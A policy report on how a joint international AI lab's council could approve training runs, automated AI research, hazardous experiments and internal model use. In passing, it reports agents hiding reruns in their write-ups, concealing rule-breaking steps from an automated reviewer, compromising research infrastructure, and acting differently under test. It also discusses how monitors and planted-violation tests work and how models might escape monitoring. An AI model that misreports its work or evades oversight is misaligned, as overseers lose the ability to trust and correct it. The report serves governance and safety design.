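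It is unclear how long this pace will last. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump mostly reflects two years of delayed progress arriving at once, after OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Broader capability indices have not broken their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively thinks the measures diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A ten-month-old trend is too new to justify an automatic yearly adjustment.

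Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures but objected to using loss as a limit, mainly because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

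Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from 19 reasoning models with published weights. Among models with equal perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same ratio held at the leading labs, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Labs under a cap would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the effect could be smaller.

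Kaplan also expects that shift and considers it dangerous, because reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

The remaining objection is that a lab can easily make its model's loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They would have technical auditors read the training code and data to catch such manipulation, and they support a cap despite its flaws, as a standard that others can improve. They worry more that researchers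 under a cap will keep finding better training methods, which thieves can steal and the lab can apply all at once when the cap rises.

A joint lab would avoid a problem with agreements between companies, which is that loss per token isn't comparable between labs that divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If a text's total loss is 1,000, dividing the text into 1,100 tokens gives a loss of 0.91 per token and dividing it into 1,450 gives 0.69, with no difference in ability. A Council compares only its own lab's models, so it only needs to use the same test text each time and measure loss per character.

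Training loss would be more useful to a Council as a warning sign than as a limit. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. If loss falls faster than staff predicted, the lab is making a stronger model than it planned, and the Council should hear about it before the run ends.

### Per-run votes, annual plans and checkpoints

Under per-run approval, Management submits each run above the threshold with its counted computation, purpose, security arrangements and expected abilities. The trigger is clear and an auditor can verify it. But the Council votes when it knows least about the model, and staff will be tempted to plan runs just below the threshold, such as 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The vote also covers only the final run, not the experiments that led to it.

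Under an annual plan, the Council votes once a year on the lab's total computation, how much goes to each purpose, and the size of the largest run. This suits EFAI because its governments already supply much of the computing time and will approve a budget anyway. The ceiling should include privately supplied computers and be set in operations rather than GPU hours, since newer chips perform more operations per hour.

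*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues for restricting research computation. In its simple model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, so halving the annual ceiling on computation would cut progress by 27%. But if AI tools made the staff four times as productive, the Council would have to cut computation to 18% of its original level to keep progress at the old pace. An annual ceiling is therefore a fairly weak way to slow progress, and it doesn't reveal what any particular model can do.

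Checkpoints would let the Council reconsider a training run if the model turns out more capable than expected. *Hauke Hillebrandt's Shortform* suggested an early version, in which a lab trains with much less computation than last time, then pauses to compare the result with the previous frontier model. In a joint lab, Management would file a forecast of loss and test scores before the run. Independent testers would measure both at fixed points, for example after a quarter, half and all of pretraining, and again during reinforcement learning. If the results beat the forecast by more than a set margin, training would stop until the Council approved its continuation.

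A new model can improve much more than the past trend predicts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 index points higher than the company's best model of two months earlier, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The previous trend of 15.7 points a year predicted a gain of 2.6. A rule requiring review of any model at least 4 points above the trend would have applied to it.

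The margin also determines how often the lab stops unnecessarily. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the lab performs 24 checks a year. A 2-point margin would cause nearly four unnecessary stops a year, while a 4-point margin would cause about one every two years.

| Design | Votes a year at EFAI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each run above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Up to 4 | The Council votes before anyone can test the model |
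| Annual plan with a ceiling | 1 | The plan can be out of date within months |
| Checkpoints | Only after a surprise | Management can pad its forecast |

The easiest way for a lab to defeat a checkpoint is to inflate its forecast of the model's capabilities, so that the model won't exceed it. Labs have less reason to do this if the Council reads the forecast before it approves the run, because a forecast of greater capabilities invites harder questions about safeguards. Testing is also technically difficult because a half-trained model answers questions badly, so testers need to give a copy some brief extra training to bring out what it can do. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that Pachocki expects to grow.

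For a lab of EFAI's size, an annual plan with checkpoints seems best. The plan would name every run expected to exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP and give a forecast for each, so the Council could approve them all in one vote. A large run missing from the plan would need its own vote. The clause on checkpoints could read: "If a checkpoint result exceeds the approved forecast by more than the stated margin, Management stops the run, secures the weights and resumes only with the Council's approval." The testers should report to the Council, because Management wrote the forecast and would have to explain the delay if a run stopped.

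## Approving automated AI research and major changes of direction

Voting on training runs is based on the assumption that people decide which runs the lab needs. That becomes less true as a lab hands its research to AI agents, models that act through tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor.

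The argument for requiring government approval of automated research goes like this:

1. AI agents can do much of a lab's research.
2. The lab's models therefore improve faster.
3. Human reviewers can't speed up to match, so they miss more.
4. As agents choose more of the experiments, staff lose control over what the lab builds.
5. Management has too much to gain from speed to set the limits alone.

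### What agents can do

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August. These figures measure activity rather than discoveries, and the agents' skills are uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) cites OpenAI's November figures, in which agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

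AI agents do best when someone else has defined success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and get a score from a separate evaluator. The study also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on each. The comparison favours the agents, since each person had one attempt and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150. Still, the agents' methods also worked on a test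 the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Agents do much worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left over half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A second model repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample. The graders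 also knew an AI had written the papers, but the work was poor enough that bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly for Epoch AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for running time. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Newer models that already knew the human technique scored higher, but still fell short of the original result.

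So agents can do much of the research once a person has picked the problem and the measure of success, but they have not yet shown that they can pick these well themselves. Drafters shouldn't assume this limit will last, because labs have already released stronger models than those tested, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Pace, review and control

It is harder to measure how much all this speeds up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably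 accounts for most of the increase. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, object that the wider debate about runaway progress relies on weaker data than most people realise. Governments that own a lab can at least give themselves a right to see the unredacted evidence.

The slowest part of the work limits the total speed-up. If AI makes a share a of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

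1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

If AI agents make 80% of a lab's work ten times faster, the lab as a whole speeds up 3.6 times. Even with infinitely fast agents, the speedup could not exceed 5 times. This limit, which follows from Amdahl's law, is a fair objection to forecasts of explosive progress, but it also makes human review more vulnerable, because if the slow fifth of the work is mostly people checking things, the easiest way to go faster is to check less. Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck.

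AI can help with the reviewing, but it misses problems. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including some in which the agent had concealed a rule-breaking step to get its method past the automated reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which safety research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that both people and agents miss, so the lab becomes confident in an unsafe model.

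The evidence that staff are losing control is weaker so far. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher was about to make a poor choice and asked models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Staff with good judgement therefore still have reason to make these decisions themselves.

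Management can also stop work voluntarily. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks, but its management also decided when to resume. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a company could gain a decisive advantage by automating first, which is a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Governments in a race might feel the same pressure, so a Council vote doesn't guarantee caution, but it does give several owners a chance to object before Management hands over a new kind of authority.

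### The thresholds companies use

The largest companies already treat automated research as a danger in their safety frameworks. In their 2025 versions, the thresholds were roughly as follows:

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher | A model can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| OpenAI | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time |
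| Google DeepMind | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

Companies revise these documents often, so a treaty shouldn't simply refer to them. They are also awkward triggers for a vote, because people could argue for months about whether a model equals an entry-level researcher. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", yet a person had needed to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents successfully completed. A measured speed-up is more objective, but establishing one takes months of faster progress. The doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic would also be far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

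### A ladder of automation

Labs automate research task by task. Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rated the current automation of each from 0 to 5. A lab could score 4 for debugging and 1 for choosing projects. A clause requiring government approval for "the automation of AI research" would therefore either apply already, if automating some tasks counted, or never apply, if every task had to be fully automated.

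An AI agent's authority changes in clearer steps than its ability. Someone has to give the agent permission to start jobs on the lab's computers, and an auditor can look up that permission. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, similarly proposes that a project run by the US government have a board to set red lines on the authority of AI systems and approve any expansion of their permissions. For a joint lab, four levels of authority are enough.

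| Level | What AI does | What people still do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Writes code and answers questions | Choose, start and interpret experiments | Management |
| 2. Execution | Runs experiments that people chose | Choose experiments and judge results | Management |
| 3. Selection | Chooses and starts experiments | Set the goal and check the work afterwards | The Council sets a limit in advance |
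| 4. Succession | Trains its successor without human sign-off | Watch, at most | The Council votes on each model |

The levels apply to individual projects, since one lab will have projects at several levels at once. Most of the work that OpenAI describes is at level 1 or 2. Chen and colleagues' project was at level 3, because its agents chose their own methods and another model approved the code.

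Level 4 is closer than it may seem. In the same study, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent used only about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until that version nearly matched the released model's scores on the ten faults. The experiment covered one late stage of training and a narrow set of tests, but the agent was already improving a frontier model. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that is a good reason to require a vote each time.

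### A cap on unsupervised computation

At level 3 the Council cannot vote on each experiment, because agents may start hundreds a day. It can limit how much computation they use before a person has to look. EFAI could adopt a clause like this:

1. An experiment is unsupervised unless a named employee has read and approved its purpose, method, data and maximum computation before it starts.
2. Unsupervised experiments may use at most 4 × 10^21 operations per project and 1.4 × 10^24 a year across the lab, including on rented computers.
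3. Experiments that pursue the same goal or build on each other's results belong to one project.
4. The lab's scheduling software refuses any job that would exceed a limit.
5. Only the Council may raise the limits, or allow a model to start or approve a training run that is itself subject to the Council's approval.

The yearly limit is 1% of EFAI's public computing allotment. The project limit is about 2,800 GPU-hours at the speed assumed for EFAI's chips, close to the amount Owen and Bye gave each model.

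Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a cheaper way to train robots in simulation. The agent plans a series of experiments that each need 500 GPU-hours, or 7.2 × 10^20 operations. The scheduler runs five and blocks the sixth, which would bring the total to 4.3 × 10^21. The researcher reads the results and either approves a written plan for more experiments or ends the project. None of this requires government action. The Council would vote only if Management wanted to raise the limit. Auditors could compare the scheduler's records with the signed approvals.

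The cap would barely affect research like that of Chen and colleagues, since training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours per fault, not counting the tests. Its main weakness is that an agent could also find an important shortcut in small experiments that fall under the cap. The cap limits only how far agents can take an idea without a person noticing.

Staff could also defeat the cap by signing plans without reading them properly. If a proper reading takes 15 minutes and an employee has five hours a day for it, that employee can review 20 plans a day. Limiting each person to 20 signatures a day would let 30 reviewers approve up to 600 experiments daily, which is probably enough for a lab of this size.

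The cap has to cover every model, because a cap on the strongest model alone would move much of the unsupervised work to the next strongest. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers in August, the computing time for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The limits should also expire each year with the lab's computing plan, since better software lets agents do more with the same number of operations.

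### Restricting only the most dangerous abilities

A general cap slows useful and dangerous research alike. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes an argument for limiting only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Many proposals for an international project would instead bring all frontier development inside it and restrict it there. The selective approach could make society better at handling the risks, weaken the incentive to race and make companies more willing to support the project. Forethought's draft design therefore has members stop training frontier models for AI research outside the joint lab.

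The plan depends on whether a lab can separate these abilities, and Forethought is unsure that it can. A model that writes good software and reasons well about statistics has most of the skills it needs for AI research. The agents that reduced deception in small models showed that safety work uses the same skills. OpenAI similarly argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

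Separating uses is easier. The Council could give unsupervised safety research its own allowance, say another 1% of the computing time, and keep the limit tight for work that makes models more capable. Management would be tempted to label ordinary research as safety research, so the extra allowance should apply only to projects that someone outside the team scores on a safety metric chosen in advance. Restricting uses does not address theft, because someone who stole the weights could use the research ability without the scheduler's limits.

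### What counts as a major change of direction

A lab can also change what it works on in a way that undermines earlier approvals. It is better to define the changes that need approval by their effect on safeguards or on people outside the lab. "Major changes of research direction" would be a poor trigger because researchers change direction often, usually without important consequences.

Many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before answering, and people or monitoring software can read this text for signs of cheating. A design that keeps the steps as internal numbers might be cheaper or more capable, but monitors could then see only what the model does. If the Council approved a model partly because staff could read its reasoning, Management shouldn't be able to remove that safeguard on its own.

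The lab can measure the effect on a small model before it builds a large one. Testers plant violations, for example by instructing the model to copy a forbidden file secretly, and count how many the monitors catch. The clause could then require the Council's approval before Management:

1. uses, in any training run that the Council must approve, a design that cuts the share of planted violations the monitors catch by ten percentage points or more, compared with the level at the Council's last approval; or
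2. starts a research programme in a field on an agreed hazard list, such as pathogen design, unless the Council has already approved a programme in that field.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the definition would treat three ordinary changes and two serious ones.

| Change | Violations caught, before and after | New hazardous field? | Council approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Finnish and Polish text to the training data | 90%, 90% | No | No |
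| Moving a third of the researchers to robotics | 90%, 89% | No | No |
| Training a model to reason more briefly | 90%, 86% | No | No |
| Replacing written reasoning with internal numbers | 90%, 55% | No | Yes |
| Starting a programme on AI-designed pathogens | 90%, 90% | Yes | Yes |

A vague clause would cover the move to robotics, which matters a great deal to the staff and the budget, even though the annual computing plan already covers it. A clause covering "any change to how a model reasons" would require a vote on briefer reasoning, even though the monitors would lose little in this case.

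A ten-point margin is reliable only with enough tests. If monitors normally catch 90% of violations, two sets of 100 planted violations would show a drop of at least ten points by chance about once in a hundred comparisons. With 400 in each set, this would almost never happen. The testers should be independent of Management and keep the planted violations secret so that staff cannot tune the monitors to them.

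Measuring from the Council's last approval prevents the lab from losing its readable reasoning through a series of steps that are each too small to count as a pivot. If three successive designs each lose four points, the third brings the total loss to twelve and requires a vote.

World models, which interest EFAI, are an awkward case because they may never have had readable reasoning to lose. While a world model only makes predictions, there is little misconduct for a monitor to catch. Once staff connect it to an agent that can act, the testers should compare that agent with the most recent one the Council approved.

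## Using dual-use research rules to define reviewable experiments

The Council can vote on a new research programme in a hazardous field, but a dangerous experiment may also arise within a programme it has already approved. Governments face the same problem in biology, where thousands of laboratories use the same microbes and equipment but only the few experiments that could seriously hurt people need review. Biologists call such experiments dual-use research because they have a legitimate purpose but someone could also use their results to do harm.

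### The US rules since 2012

In 2011, two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy that required closer review of a project only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and involved one of seven listed kinds of experiment. Making anthrax bacteria resistant to an antibiotic met both conditions. Reading their genome met only the first, and making a harmless gut bacterium resistant met only the second. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for reviewing projects that met both conditions.

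A scientist could apply this test in minutes, but the list of agents went out of date. It never included the coronavirus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2003, and the government did not update the list until 2024.

A 2017 framework defined reviewable work by a pathogen's properties instead of its name. It covered work likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that experimenters had made more transmissible or more deadly. The funding agency had to identify such work and refer it to the health department for review. In the framework's first five years, the department reviewed fewer than five projects. The low count could mean that such experiments were very rare or that the agency read the definition narrowly. Public totals for the 2012 rules are hard to find because institutions did most of those reviews themselves.

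The 2024 policy combined the two approaches. Category 1 covered nine kinds of experiment on a longer list of agents, and Category 2 covered enhanced pandemic pathogens. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025 but has almost no track record, because an executive order issued the day before had called for its replacement. The order also suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful. By September 2025, the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025). Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

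The replacement came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It keeps the seven kinds of experiment from 2012 almost unchanged:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
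- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The policy no longer uses a short list of agents, a change that *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes as a shift from regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The test now depends on whether a project might produce a listed outcome and whether it could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or trade losses in an important farm product. A project cannot get federal funding if it could have such consequences and either seeks a listed outcome or carries a substantial risk of one. If it only might produce a listed outcome, an independent body reviews it and should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

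This policy is in force in late 2026, but its review system is incomplete. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH sets its requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. The shorter deadline passed in mid-November, apparently without guidance from NIH, so reviews cannot yet start for some scientists who have been waiting since 2025.

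### What scientists object to

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but he expects this policy to be hard to apply and thinks it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to scare people away from infectious-disease research. The paused projects give the critics some support. They include work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and 虎嗅网 reports that agencies also stopped antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

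In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) replies that one clear standard now replaces several complex and subjective ones. It adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not ban essential medical products. The policy also excludes results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, which should spare much ordinary work. The claim that the standard is clear is harder to accept, because a tuberculosis researcher who grows bacteria alongside a drug to see how resistance arises still has to guess whether the result could harm society. An unsure official will probably say no, since nobody blames officials for a treatment that was never developed.

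The other weakness is that researchers classify their own work. The lead scientist states in writing whether the work falls under the policy, and the institution certifies the answer. The review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, and a false "no" can lead to a five-year loss of federal funding.

Suppose a scientist who honestly answers "yes" must wait 90 days, and one caught falsely answering "no" loses five years of funding. If auditors check a quarter of the "no" answers and always spot a false one, a scientist who lies loses an expected 1.25 years of funding, so honesty is the better choice. Even a 5% audit rate would be about enough. But a scientist whose three-year project would be banned outright loses three years by telling the truth, and auditors would have to check 60% of the "no" answers to outweigh that. The scientists with the most dangerous projects therefore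 have the strongest reason to hide them.

### A two-part test for AI

The biology rules may not cover an AI lab's own work. The US policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make such an agent.

The structure of the dual-use research rules carries over to AI, with a class of model replacing the list of agents and a class of result replacing the list of experiments. A list of named models would become outdated even faster than a list of microbes, so the class should depend on how the lab made the model or what the model can do. OpenAI's Astra, for example, would qualify by ability, because the company said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious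 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The results should be defined specifically, because a phrase like "serious consequences for society" could cover much of a frontier lab's work.

In AI, a rule about intended results would cover every safety test, because testers find out whether a model is dangerous by asking it to do dangerous things. The wording below includes a standing approval for these tests.

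1. A covered model is one that needed the Council's approval to train, one that learned mainly from such a model's outputs, or one that has crossed a danger threshold in the lab's safety framework.
2. Management must obtain the Council's approval before using a covered model in a project that aims at, or could foreseeably produce:
   - an attack that works against encryption or software that people outside the lab rely on, or that makes the best known attack at least 1,000 times cheaper;
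   - a design or method that would substantially help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon;
   - a way for a model to escape monitoring or resist shutdown;
   - a general method for removing a model's safeguards.
3. A result is foreseeable if either of two experts outside the project, after reading the plan, puts its chance at 5% or more.
4. A test that follows a protocol approved by the Council needs no further approval.
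5. If any project appears to have produced a listed result, staff stop that line of work and secure the outputs, and Management reports to the Council within 24 hours. Staff may continue only to check the result or protect those at risk, until the Council approves more.

Item 3 takes the decision away from the people who want to run the experiment. The workload is manageable if the experts review project plans rather than individual experiments. At a lab with 400 projects a year, each expert would read about eight plans a week, which takes two hours at 15 minutes each. Auditors should still compare a sample of plans with the computer logs, because a project leader can leave out the part that would raise concerns. The 5% figure is a judgement, but it is definite enough for experts to dispute, unlike the phrase "could potentially result".

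| Project | Covered model? | Listed result intended or foreseeable? | Council approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model from scratch to translate Finnish contracts | No | No | No |
| Using the lab's strongest model to speed up a robot simulator | Yes | No | No |
| Using a small, weak model to look for flaws in a popular web browser | No | Yes | No |
| Testing whether the strongest model can escape a closed test environment, under an approved protocol | Yes | Yes | No, already given |
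| Using the strongest model to search for attacks on an encryption standard that banks use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The translation and robotics projects are routine, and the test does not cover them. The browser project is harder to decide. It could find a serious flaw, but anyone can try the same thing with a model downloaded from the internet, so requiring a vote would add little protection. If the small model does find a flaw, item 5 still applies, because the duty to report does not depend on the class of model.

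Staff could try to split the bank project, with one team building a general mathematics agent and another later applying it to encryption. The first team would not need approval, and probably shouldn't need it. The second team would, because it uses a covered model for a listed purpose.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Encryption research shows that a review of plans can miss what an experiment will find. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest key size, the attack cut the estimated number of steps needed to recover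 a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger keys remain impractical to break.

Under the sample wording, the HAWK project would not have needed a vote, because nobody relied on HAWK yet. This seems right, since cryptographers publish candidate schemes so that others will attack them before anyone uses them. Anthropic told the designers in June and published in July, after sharing advance copies with the US government and industry partners. But the company also asked how researchers should react if a model broke a system in real use.

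Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat. They have reported them to the US government and withheld their methods.

A Council reading the plans for those tests would have seen an ordinary check of a new model's abilities. It should have approved them, since a lab that doesn't test for an ability may accidentally release a model that has it. Even the model misjudged what was foreseeable. In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude at first refused to look for better attacks because it considered them impossible. After some encouragement, it found one 200 to 800 times faster, though only against a weakened version of the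 cipher.

Item 5 covers dangers like these, which appear in an experiment's results but not in its plan. Its precedent is the US biology policy, which requires a scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research to stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The policy also allows penalties for failing to recognise such work. A lab should punish concealment but not honest slowness, because otherwise its staff may avoid looking closely at their results.

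The drafter also has to decide when the 24 hours begin. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to confirm because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A theoretical speed-up is much harder to confirm. Claude developed the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If the 24 hours began only once researchers were confident, the finding could circulate inside the lab for weeks, but if they began with every claim a model makes, the Council would receive mostly mistaken reports. A reasonable compromise is to begin the 24 hours when a qualified employee thinks the result is probably right, or has failed to rule it out within seven days.

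### How far a stop should reach

The US response went beyond individual findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the government had been talking privately since the summer, and that the government asked the labs to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's stopped in November. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, is also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and first access to significant findings.

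OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government was right to take these decisions. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies will do the same research. One of Geo News's anonymous sources said the restrictions set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Spreading details of an unpatched weakness is dangerous, but pausing the whole field stops people from finding the next weakness before an attacker does. Item 5 therefore stops one line of work and lets staff keep checking the result and helping those at risk. A wider pause should require a separate Council vote.

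A national clearance rule would be worse for a joint lab than for an American company. Some non-American cryptographers already risk having the US classify their work and bar them from seeing it. If one of EFAI's seven countries could do this, researchers from the other six might lose access to a discovery their governments had paid for. If one country's intelligence agency saw a report first, it could also exploit a weakness while the other members were still exposed. The statutes should require members to recognise each other's clearances, and Management should send each report to one named security official in every member state at the same time.

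Somebody also has to tell users of the broken system. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages from the US government and technology companies, which left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. An EDIC's 15-day publication rule could force a similar announcement before a fix was ready, so any exception in its statutes for sensitive details should last until operators have had time to fix the affected systems.

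## Approving use of a model inside the lab

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models that the public could not use. Labs normally use new models before the public can, because their engineers can start as soon as training ends, while release has to wait for safety tests, customer software and enough chips to serve the public. Some models are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model called Model 2, which in mid-July was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

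Internal use may also be more dangerous than use by customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as less likely when customers use its models than when Anthropic does. A copy of Claude used by an Anthropic engineer might be able to edit the software that trains the next Claude, which a customer's copy can't do.

### What can go wrong inside

The simplest danger is bad code. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the lab's logging software, and the agent, by mistake or deliberately, drops the records that the security monitors depend on. The lab could train its next model before anyone notices. When models do AI research, their errors can also end up in their successors.

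Hastings-Woodhouse points out that someone could steal a model's weights while it is in internal use, or that its own developers could misuse it. Each extra user adds an account that an attacker could break into. If an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting into each account in a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1% with ten users and 33% with 400. A stolen account lets the attacker use the model, though not necessarily copy its weights.

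Internal use at a joint lab can also give one member government an advantage over the others, a problem a company doesn't have. Suppose officials from the host country's cyber agency work in the building and try a new model in March, while the other six governments first see it in September. For six months, the host can look for flaws in everyone's software with a tool that all seven governments paid for. The lab should therefore count visiting officials as users and offer access to every member's officials on the same day.

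A model used inside the lab may also lack safeguards that the public version has. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with building biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. An approval should therefore list the safeguards that apply to internal users, including contractors.

### Tests that reached real systems

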